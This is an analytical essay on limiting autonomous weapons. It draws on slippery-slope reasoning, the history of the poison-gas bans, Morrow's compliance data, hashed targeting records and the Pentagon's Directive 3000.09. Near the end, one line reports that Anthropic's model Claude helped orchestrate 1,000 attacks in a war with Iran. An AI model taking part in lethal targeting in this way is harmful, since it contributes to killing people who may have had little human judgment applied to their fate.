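According to *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification, so a slippery slope is a series of justifications as well as actions. For drones, the useful test is whether the reason for one extension would also justify the next. If an army lengthens its drones' searches because enemy jammers now reach two kilometres further, it will have the same reason to lengthen them again when the jammers reach four. A reason with a natural limit is safer, since a missile that arrives in three seconds can justify only a very short window.

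Volokh did not think slippery slopes were inevitable. If the people who want a moderate change hold the deciding votes, they can vote with the enthusiasts for the first step and then with the opponents against the next. He also worried that people would reject useful steps for fear of what might follow. A government might oppose an exception for guns that shoot down missiles because it expects the exception to grow. His remedy was a firm limit further along, such as a constitutional right, which lets people accept a moderate measure without risking an extreme one. This suggests that a graded standard for weapons would be safer inside a hard outer limit. Army lawyers could argue about whether a search on a particular street should last four minutes or six if everyone knew that no search could last more than ten.

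### An arbitrary place to stop

One objection to the ten-minute limit is that ten is arbitrary. A well-known thought experiment about Gandhi shows why an arbitrary limit may still be worth having. Someone offers him a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill removes 1% of his reluctance to commit murder. One pill seems harmless, since a Gandhi who is 99% as reluctant will behave almost exactly as before. But each pill makes him slightly more comfortable with murder when he decides about the next, so if he decides about each one separately, he may take them all.

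If Gandhi refused even the first pill, he would give up a great deal of money for little reason. He can do better by deciding beforehand to stop at five and giving his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five works as a stopping place, despite having no moral significance, because he chose it before the pills affected him and would lose his possessions by going further.

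In wartime, each month's experience with longer searches acts like the pills, changing what officers regard as normal. An army could choose its limit in peacetime and make it hard to change, for example by requiring a parliamentary vote for any increase or by buying drones whose batteries run out after ten minutes. The battery is probably better, because a frightened parliament can vote quickly and a factory takes longer to change. But soldiers have become good at modifying drones, and a battery that limits a search also limits the drone's range.

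Gandhi's bargain also involves only himself, whereas two armies need to share a stopping place, or at least know each other's. A fixed number also looks foolish in cases just past the limit. An eleventh minute over open sea would probably hurt no one, and a general who loses a ship for lack of that minute will have a strong argument for changing the rule. The losses from holding firm are easy to point to, while the losses it prevents would have come later, and nobody can say exactly what they would have been.

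### Slow decay, sudden collapse and revival

Researchers who study international norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave, disagree about whether such limits really die. According to Deitelhoff et al. (2013), scholars in the 1990s focused on how norms emerge and spread, but later work has portrayed some norms, such as the ban on torture, as eroding and others, such as the norm against using mercenaries, as dead.

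In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. They found that states challenge a norm by not complying when it is not part of an international system of negotiation. This is discouraging for limits in war, because a government that dislikes a peacetime rule can ask for a conference, but an army at war has no such forum and can express its disagreement only by breaking the rule, as when it flies a longer search than the rule allows.

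The two political scientists had already argued in 2012 that norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare had decayed. *Why norms rarely die* disputes such claims. It accepts that compliance rises and falls, that interpretations shift and that governments create exceptions, but it treats these as changes in a norm that still exists. *How Norms Die*, a study of torture and assassination in American security policy, also warns that reports of a norm's death are often exaggerated. President Obama arguably revived the norm against torture in 2009, when he moved to prohibit cruel treatment of detainees soon after taking office.

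Part of this disagreement is about what survival means. A norm can survive for decades as an idea that governments still profess and sometimes return to. But what the norm forbids that year matters more to soldiers and civilians in a particular war, for whom a later revival comes too late.

Submarine warfare also shows that a clearly worded limit can fail in war. A 1936 protocol required submarines, in most circumstances, to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Germany dropped the rule in stages during the first year of the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule was fairly precise, which made breaches obvious, but following it removed much of what made submarines useful, because a submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to sink.

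Bright-line rules and graded standards tend to fail differently. When an army breaks a bright-line rule, its enemy, its allies and its own officers know it and can respond. Their response may restore the limit, or both sides may drop it within weeks. A graded standard can weaken for years without a clear breach to respond to, though it may also survive in a weaker form under pressure that would have broken a stricter rule.

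### Telling who chose the target

All of this assumes that an army can see what its enemy is doing. Troops can recognise a gas attack by its symptoms, but they have to rely on indirect signs to tell whether a person chose a drone's target. If a drone keeps turning towards a vehicle after jammers have cut its radio link, it might have chosen the target itself, or it might be following a tank that a soldier had already marked.

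Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little such a sign proves. Suppose an army believes that software chose the target in 20% of enemy drone strikes. It then finds a sign that appears in 60% of autonomous strikes and in 30% of strikes directed by a human. Out of 100 strikes, 20 are autonomous and 12 of those show the sign. The other 80 are human-directed and 24 of those show it. The probability that a strike with the sign was autonomous is

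(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 12/36 ≈ 33%.

Now suppose the sign appears in 95% of autonomous strikes and only 1% of human-directed ones. The same calculation gives

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 19/19.8 ≈ 96%.

A sign is more useful the more rarely it appears in innocent cases. Symptoms of mustard gas are close to the 96% example. For drones, the nearest equivalent might be a captured weapon whose memory shows that it was searching and that nobody had marked a target. Capturing one takes luck, and an army can program its drones to erase their memories.

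A probability of 33% is probably too low to act on. As in the earlier example of retaliation, a working limit might be worth 10 a month and a war without it 4. Keeping the limit while the enemy secretly breaks it might be worth only 1 to the victim. If p is the probability that the enemy is cheating, continued restraint is worth 10 − 9p on average, and abandoning the limit is worth 4. The victim should abandon it only when

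10 − 9p < 4, or p > 2/3.

On these numbers, an army that has only the weaker sign should do nothing, even though one in three strikes that look like this is a breach. An enemy who understands this can keep breaching the limit.

A graded standard makes the victim's problem worse because it adds doubt about what the rule requires to doubt about what happened. The victim may be 96% sure that software chose the target but only 60% sure that the human judgment behind the strike fell below "appropriate". The chance of a breach is then 0.96 × 0.6, or about 58%, which is again below the two-thirds threshold. If the rule required a human to pick each target, 96% would be enough.

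Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. A sign that is twice as common in autonomous strikes as in others doubles the odds that a strike was autonomous, so four independent signs of this kind would raise the initial 20% probability to 80%. But the signs are rarely independent. Heavy jamming, for example, could explain both the missing radio signal and an odd flight path, and an army that counted them separately would become too confident.

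An army could instead study thousands of strikes together. If x is the autonomous share, the weaker sign should appear in a fraction 0.6x + 0.3(1 − x) of all strikes. Finding it in 36% of them would imply that x is 20%, even if nobody could tell which strikes were autonomous. But this method requires very good knowledge of how human operators behave. If the sign really appears in 35% of human-directed strikes instead of 30%, the same 36% implies that only 4% were autonomous. A slightly different style of flying could therefore create the appearance of a breach or hide a real one, and either army could choose its style for that purpose.

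### Records of human decisions

If outside observation is too weak, enemies could in principle agree to inspect each other. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that enemies seldom do so because monitoring thorough enough to show compliance can also expose military secrets that make an attack easier. If no level of inspection can show compliance without exposing too much, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great-power arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

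Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how two features of a technology affect arms control. The first is how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the second is how deeply it is integrated into military organisations and the civilian economy. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the uses are hard to tell apart, and intrusive inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated, so arms control is hardest when both are true.

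Autonomy in weapons looks like a difficult case by this reasoning, although the relevant distinction is between two military uses. An inspector would have to examine the software and the orders to tell a drone that attacks a marked tank from one that searches for its own targets. An enemy who saw the software would also learn what the drone recognises as a tank, and therefore how to disguise one.

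In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to reduce this conflict. An army would keep a tamper-proof record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and deposit only a short digital fingerprint of the record, known as a cryptographic hash, with an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but changing even one detail of the record produces a different fingerprint. If somebody later questioned a strike, the army would produce the record, and the international body could confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit.

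Much of this could work even between enemies. An army can publish fingerprints without talking to the other side or trusting it, and can mix in dummy ones to hide how many strikes it has carried out. The other side does not need to check every attack either. It could keep its own list of strikes and ask a neutral inspector to examine 60 of them at random. If 5% had no valid record of a human decision, the chance of finding at least one would be

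1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The sample has to come from the victim's list. If it came from the deposited records, an army could hide an autonomous strike by never recording it.

The record is most vulnerable when the army makes it. A digital fingerprint can show that a file has not changed, but not that it was accurate to begin with. An army could record an operator pressing "approve" while software made the choice, or assign a soldier to press the button for every drone in a swarm. If the radio link is cut, a drone may find its target alone and then blow up, destroying the best evidence of what it did. The record at the command post would show only what the operator knew at launch.

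Records would make some rules much easier to check than others. If a human must pick each target, the file should contain a picture of a particular vehicle that a person marked before the link went down. An inspector could check for it in about a minute. If the rule requires appropriate judgment, the file would show how long the search lasted, how large the area was and what the operator saw on the screen, but the inspector would still have to decide whether that amounted to appropriate judgment.

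Evidence of a breach would also be hard to get quickly during a war. Few generals would let a neutral inspector see last week's targeting video while the same units were still using the same methods. They might release it after a year, when the secrets were out of date, but a breach could then continue for a year before anyone confirmed it. The threat of retaliation that far in the future would do little to discourage cheating.

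Records could be more useful to people who can get them without the enemy's consent. A military court could demand them from its own army during or after the war. A country that supplies drones to an ally could make the records a condition of the sale, inspect them every month and stop deliveries if the searches kept getting longer.

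## What the record of poison gas shows about clear rules

Violations of a ban on gas are much easier to prove than violations of a limit on autonomy would be, and the gas ban is Schelling's best example of a simple limit that enemies kept. But the European powers had already banned gas shells in 1899, and that earlier ban collapsed within a year of the start of the First World War. Comparing the two bans helps to show how much their wording affected the result.

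### The ban that failed

At The Hague in 1899, governments signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, agreeing not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Nobody had yet developed such a shell. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) explains that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only to wars among the countries that had joined it, and it lapsed if an outsider entered the war on either side. The United States did not join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, thought choking men with gas was no worse than drowning a ship's crew with a torpedo.

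The declaration was a bright-line rule because it applied only to shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas. But an army could come very close to a gas attack without firing one of those shells.

French troops used small tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and French officials described the vapour as not deadly. In October Germany fired shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading gas was not their "sole object". On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could claim to have kept the declaration. It also argued that chlorine was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. A few days before the attack, German communiqués had accused the British of using gas.

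Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders that September. In December Germany added phosgene, a deadlier gas, but still released it from cylinders. France put phosgene into artillery shells early in 1916. The declaration banned such shells, and France defended them as a reprisal. In July 1917 Germany began firing shells filled with mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. By then the declaration had arguably stopped binding anyone under its own terms, because the United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war in April. This was a good legal excuse for using gas, but hardly anyone needed one by that point. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, according to the usual estimate.

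The loopholes probably made each step easier to defend to neutral countries and to the public at home, but the governments involved wanted gas enough that they would likely have used it under a better text. The Hague rules on land warfare also prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons" in general, and chlorine is fairly clearly a poison, but this broader rule did not stop anyone either. Germany had a strong chemical industry, a shortage of shells and a front line it could not break, and its enemies were not prepared to let it be the only side using gas.

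The declaration was also precise without being simple. No two enemies would independently think of "no projectiles whose sole object is to spread gas".

### A simpler rule with a threat behind it

Diplomats came close to adopting a looser limit after the war. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, allowing its use against soldiers but not against cities or other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. According to Price and Tannenwald, the other delegates went along because the ban seemed only to repeat earlier promises, and because the war had left them with little faith in such promises.

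The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The failed declaration of 1899 eventually helped by letting later diplomats present a new ban as an old one. Chemical industry lobbyists in the United States and Britain also helped, unintentionally. To win tariffs and keep the army's gas departments alive, they wildly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, which frightened the public into wanting a ban.

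The protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices, so it no longer mattered whether the gas came from a shell or a cylinder. But it bans only use, so countries could still make and store gas. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations that bound them only towards other members and left them free to use gas against an enemy who used it first. In effect, this made the protocol a ban on first use, enforced by each side's stockpile.

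The US Senate declined to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Senator David Reed objected that, without gas, soldiers would have to shoot and bayonet people they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. Neither the United States nor Japan ratified the protocol until the 1970s.

### Restraint in Europe, gas in Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and it dropped mustard gas from aircraft anyway. Some observers concluded that gas would be routine in the next European war. Instead, Britain and Germany exchanged assurances in September 1939 that they would not use gas first, and apart from a few disputed incidents the main European powers kept it off the battlefield until the end. (This restraint did not extend beyond the battlefield. Germany murdered millions of people with gas, most of them Jews, in its extermination camps.)

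Governments were sometimes strongly tempted to use gas. British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940. In 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, and he complained that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any gas the Allies had, but did not use them even against the Normandy landings. German advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too.

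The limit also survived a serious accident. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas injured hundreds of people. The Allies kept the cargo secret at first, but they worked out what had happened and did not treat it as a German gas attack. Such a simple ban made it relatively easy to tell an accident from a change of policy, since a change of policy would have led to more attacks.

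Japan used gas in China from 1937, but not in any comparable way against the United States or Britain. Clarity alone does not easily explain this difference. The rule "no gas" was as clear in Ethiopia and China as in France, but neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

### Fear, stigma and inconvenience

Fear of retaliation explains that contrast well, and governments' public warnings to each other during the war suggest that they took the threat seriously. It explains some other cases badly. Price and Tannenwald point out that armies also refrained from using gas in the Spanish Civil War and the Korean War, where they faced no threat of retaliation in kind. They make the same argument about the Pacific islands, where gas could have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. The Pacific case is less clear than they suggest, because Japan still had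 gas that it could have used against America's Chinese allies.

Britain and Germany could each expect retaliation for bombing cities, but they bombed them anyway. If fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas but not of incendiary bombs, something must have made gas seem different. Richard Price argues that it was stigma. People had come to see gas as a weapon that decent countries did not use, so using it first had a political significance that another bombing raid did not. The stigma had an ugly side, since it was partly about how "civilized" countries should treat each other, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation.

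The excuses governments give for using gas are one sign of its stigma. Germany openly defended chlorine in 1915 as no worse than artillery. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general ban while asserting a right to defend its territory. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the large gas attack in Syria in 2013 was reinforcing the taboo, partly because both sides denied responsibility. Each decade without gas also made its use seem stranger. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price said that the public had got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

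However, a government can deny using gas and still use it. Iraq was reluctant to defend gas in public but killed thousands of people with it, and the Syrian government went on using chlorine for years after 2013. Stigma seems to have changed what governments were willing to say more reliably than what they did.

The other main explanation is that generals did not much want gas. It depends on the wind, needs special equipment and storage, and slows down an attacker who has to cross contaminated ground. Masks and protective clothing also work fairly well against it. But military staffs have disagreed about its military value for a century, and some rated it highly. The armies of 1939 were also badly prepared to use gas, and Price and Tannenwald think the ban itself was a large part of the reason. An officer with a limited budget has little incentive to spend it on a weapon he expects his government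 to forbid.

These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking only at gas, because all of them predict restraint between Britain and Germany. Looking at other limits in the same war helps.

### Three limits in one war

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits on gas, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the bombing of cities. He judged the strength of each limit before the Second World War by how specific it was, how long it had lasted, how well it had withstood challenges and how widely governments accepted it. By these measures, the submarine rules were the strongest, followed by the gas ban and then the limits on bombing.

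The submarine rules broke down first, although they should have lasted longest if stronger and clearer limits last longer. Germany began abandoning them in the opening weeks of the war, while the gas ban held throughout. The limits on bombing survived between Britain and Germany into 1940, even though no treaty in force contained them.

Legro argued that each armed service had its own beliefs about how to win a war, and followed the rules that suited those beliefs. German submarine commanders saw attacks on trade as their main purpose and pressed their government to drop the rules against them. The British navy believed in battleships and gave submarines a smaller role, and it was slower to drop the rules. Britain's air force had built its identity as an independent service around bombing the enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force put more emphasis on supporting the army. Legro therefore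 expected Britain to be keener to escalate the bombing, and he found that it was. Neither the British nor the German army had much enthusiasm for gas.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a government can secure restraint just by writing a specific rule, but weaker evidence against Schelling. The duty to get a merchant ship's crew to safety was specific but not simple, because it lapsed if the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which allowed Germany to argue that they were no longer ordinary merchant ships. A ban on sinking any merchant ship would have been closer to "no gas". But it is hard to believe that Germany would have kept that ban either, since it wanted submarines to sink merchant ships.

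The bombing of cities fits the case for simple rules better. Both sides said at first that they would attack only military objectives, which left each air force to decide how much harm to nearby civilians was acceptable. Britain started bombing industrial targets in the Ruhr in May 1940. By February 1942 it had instructed its bombers to concentrate on the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. Factories and their workers contribute to a war, so each step had a military justification, and the term "military objective" came to include whole districts of housing.

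Legro's comparison covers only three limits and a few countries, and the law may partly shape what an army believes. If the British and German armies disliked gas because twenty years of bans had discouraged them from training with it, then the ban explains some of the restraint that he attributes to military culture. His submarine case is harder to explain this way, because years of legal restrictions did not make the German navy lose interest in sinking merchant ships.

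### Compliance across a century of wars

James Morrow, another political scientist, studied many more wars in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He found that compliance was worse on subjects where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules. A longer version, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), gives the counts. Each case is a pair of enemies in a twentieth-century war, and Morrow recorded whether each side kept the relevant rules.

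| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 (23%) | 9 |
| Ceasefires and flags of truce | 34 | 21 (62%) | 15 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 (75%) | 27 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 (76%) | 16 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 (93%) | 62 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 (97%) | 40 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 (97%) | 29 |
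| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 (98%) | 79 |

Gas has easily the best record, though Morrow's method makes it look better than it is. If historians had not reported chemical or biological weapons in a war, he counted both sides as complying, even if neither had any. By contrast, he left countries without an air force out of the figures for bombing. When he had no evidence about one side's treatment of civilians, he assumed it had committed some violations, as even a well-disciplined army would. The gap between 23% and 98% is therefore partly a result of the coding, but it is probably too large for the coding to explain fully, since the best-documented wars also contain far more attacks on civilians than gas attacks.

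Morrow attributes the pattern to central control. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Central control affects retaliation as well as discipline. When a few soldiers murder prisoners, the enemy cannot easily tell whether the soldiers' government ordered it, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. A gas attack almost certainly reflects a decision higher up. Bombing and naval warfare fall in between, because pilots and ships' captains have some freedom to break the rules on their own. *Assessing Variation across Issues*, in Morrow's later book (2014), applies the same finding to case studies of gas, bombing, the treatment of civilians and war at sea.

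The figures also support the view that retaliation mattered. In 14 of the 23 pairs in which somebody used chemical or biological weapons, only one side did. Violations against civilians were one-sided in just 9 of 88 pairs. Armies seem to have used gas mainly against enemies who could not or would not respond with it. When enemies did respond to a violation, whatever the subject, they usually did so quickly. Morrow estimates an almost five-in-six chance that a side would commit its own first violation within five days of the enemy's.

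Morrow scored each side's violations by how plainly illegal they were. To his surprise, when both countries had ratified a treaty, they retaliated about as strongly against disputed violations as against plain ones. Clarity made a difference only when at least one of them had not ratified. Elsewhere in the same work, he writes that countries respond more strongly to clear violations, which is hard to reconcile with this result. His data included only ten cases of disputed violations between countries that had both ratified, so he could easily have missed an effect.

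Even a firmer result would leave Schelling's claim partly untested, because Morrow measured the clarity only of violations that happened, and a simple rule should help mainly by preventing them. Comparing war at sea with war in the air is more informative. Detailed treaties governed naval warfare and no treaty in force governed bombing, yet enemies broke the rules at almost the same rate in both, so precise law alone did not produce much restraint.

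### Tear gas and the edge of the ban

The word "gas" also has a borderline case, tear gas, and armies have used it to test the rule since 1914. American forces began using tear gas in Vietnam in 1965. The US government said at first that it would save lives where civilians were mixed in with enemy fighters, and that police used the same gas on rioters at home. Troops soon used it to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers so that they could shoot them. The United States used about 7,000 tonnes of CS, the main type of tear gas, during the war. It also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicides, including Agent Orange, to destroy crops and the forest that hid its enemies.

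The United States had still not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and maintained that it did not cover herbicides or tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that it covered both. When the United States ratified the protocol in 1975, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around bases. He also renounced the first use of tear gas, except to save lives in defensive situations such as rescuing a downed aircrew or controlling rioting prisoners.

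In the First World War, armies went from tear gas to chlorine in about eight months. In Vietnam, the United States used tear gas for years without moving on to lethal gas. The history of gas may have made the difference between irritating and killing a second limit, clear enough to be kept even after the limit on using any gas had been broken. The United States also had little need to escalate, because its enemy had no gas and American forces had plenty of other ways to kill. Still, Vietnam is a counterexample to the view that any exception must eventually destroy a ban.

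The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the protocol. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it has inspectors. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* counts 193 member countries as of April 2024. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors certified in July 2023 that the last of it was gone.

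The convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. The definition therefore covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Members may keep tear gas for law enforcement, including riot control, but may not use it "as a method of warfare". The convention does not define that phrase, and the United States still considers the exceptions that Ford made to be lawful. Herbicides appear only in the preamble. So even the strictest arms control treaty in force applies a graded standard to tear gas, because the same canister can be legal or illegal depending on what counts as warfare.

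In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Russia denies this. International inspectors have since found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front.

### How autonomous weapons compare

Armies already use some autonomous weapons, but the history of gas shows that earlier use does not rule out a later ban, provided that the new rule is simple enough to mark a fresh start. Governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol only seven years after a war in which both sides had used enormous quantities of gas.

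The stigma against autonomous weapons is at an early stage. The idea of a machine choosing whom to kill disturbs many people, but governments that want these weapons still defend them openly, often on the ground that they could be more accurate than a frightened soldier. Germany made this kind of argument for chlorine in 1915, and Reed made it to the Senate. Governments stopped making it about gas only after the ban had become respectable, which took decades. Autonomous weapons have also not yet been used in an attack that the whole world remembers, as gas was at Ypres.

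Two well-equipped armies could retaliate in kind with autonomous weapons, but the prospect would be less frightening than gas was. British families in 1939 carried gas masks because they expected gas attacks on their cities. A soldier who already faces hundreds of drones flown by human pilots has less reason to dread the first autonomous one, so his government risks less by provoking retaliation. The threat would be more serious if autonomous weapons could carry out attacks that human operators could not, such as a swarm hunting people through an entire city.

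The largest difference between gas and autonomous weapons is in how much armed forces want them. British and German generals preferred other weapons to gas, so the ban mostly took away something they could do without. An army whose drones keep crashing because of jamming wants autonomy for roughly the same reason the German navy wanted its submarines to sink ships without warning. In both cases, the rule makes the weapon much less useful. Submarines are therefore probably a closer comparison than gas for drones at the front, though gas may be a better one for uses of autonomy that armies value less.

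Gas required special factories, depots and protective equipment, so a government could prevent its use by not sending it to the front. A government could keep similar control over autonomy if drones accepted only targeting software from a central office. But many front-line units modify their own drones, and a unit that can install its own software can add autonomy without the government's help. On Morrow's evidence, a limit on autonomy would then look less like the rule against gas and more like the rules on prisoners, which at least one side broke in 93% of cases.

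## The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012 the United States has tried to keep decisions about autonomy in weapons away from front-line units. The Pentagon's policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January and combines a graded standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", with definitions and procedures that are quite exact in places.

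### What the directive requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A weapon can meet this design requirement even if a hurried commander barely thinks before launching it. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must separately act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their own rules of engagement. The directive's glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

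The directive treats the engagement window similarly. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise stop or request more operator input. This requirement guards against a drone that keeps searching for targets after it should have stopped, but it sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a 33-hour search of a district, a drone that searches for 33 hours meets the requirement.

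Other duties are easier to check. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again after software changes. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as the defence policy website War on the Rocks points out. It does not require a "human in the loop" either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that this phrase had never appeared in the Pentagon's policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it. But in mid-2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).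 If a defence official describes the policy this way, an enemy has little chance of working out what it permits.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but this probably changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

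A specific target group might be one particular formation of enemy tanks. The Department of Defense expressly excludes general classes of targets from this term, even a single model of tank. This is close to a bright line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A drone is semi-autonomous if it follows the tank a soldier marked on his screen, but autonomous if it searches a district for any armoured vehicle.

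A weapon's category can also depend on how its crew uses it. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only targets the operator chose are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The case for calling the same missile semi-autonomous would be weaker if a crew fired it blindly into a busy strait.

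Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

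Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or if they protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. These defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select "materiel" targets, such as missiles, rather than people. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

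Anduril's Altius drone and the Phalanx gun on warships show how much depends on the category. On a plain reading of the directive, the same hardware can move in and out of senior review:

| Weapon and intended use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Altius, with an operator selecting every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Altius, selecting targets for an attack while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
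| Phalanx, shooting down missiles aimed at its crewed ship under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Phalanx, selecting and firing at people on shore under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |

Testing, legal review and the standard of appropriate judgment apply in every row. The rows differ in whether senior officials outside the unit and the programme must also agree. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval, so a commander who has an Altius for the use in the first row needs that approval before using it as described in the second.

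A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new review if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. This is the directive's main protection against gradual loosening, and a fairly good one, because officials must compare the new version with what they first approved rather than with recent practice. But "substantially" is a matter of degree. The directive lists changes in algorithms, missions, environments, target sets and expected enemy countermeasures, but not in the length of the search. Officials could treat a much longer search as a new mission, but they don't have to. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when pressure to loosen a limit would be greatest.

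Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply these rules. According to Lawfare, some department leaders saw the 2012 review process as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, which suggests that even a vague standard can restrain people when the paperwork is daunting. But a Pentagon spokesperson asked about the reviews by DefenseScoop (2023) declined to discuss them for any particular weapon. The Pentagon's reviewers may have clarified the standard through their decisions, as courts do in peacetime, but neither the public nor an enemy can read those decisions.

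### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Excluding simple mines makes sense, but excluding the encapsulated torpedo mine is harder to justify. The directive covers guided munitions that select targets automatically, so it might cover the torpedo but not the mine that launches it.

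It also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human planner may therefore not need the senior review, even if the planner accepts nearly every recommendation. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran.

### The case for leaving the amount open

American officials have good reasons for refusing to name a fixed amount of human control. Suppose a rule required a person to study each target for one minute. If 12 missiles are 90 seconds from a ship with one operator, the operator can study only one for the full minute before the rest arrive. When a loitering munition is over a city, a minute may be far too short to find out whether a family is inside the target building. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the US military academy at West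 Point, reports that American diplomats regularly make this argument. They add that the right amount can differ even between functions of one weapon. A navigation system, for example, needs less attention than the software that determines when to fire.

Requiring a minimum amount of human involvement can also distract people from the decision to authorise an attack. War on the Rocks argues that talk of humans "in the loop" falsely implies constant supervision, which even conventional weapons lack. On this view, the law should focus on the person who authorises the attack and whether that person knew enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings.
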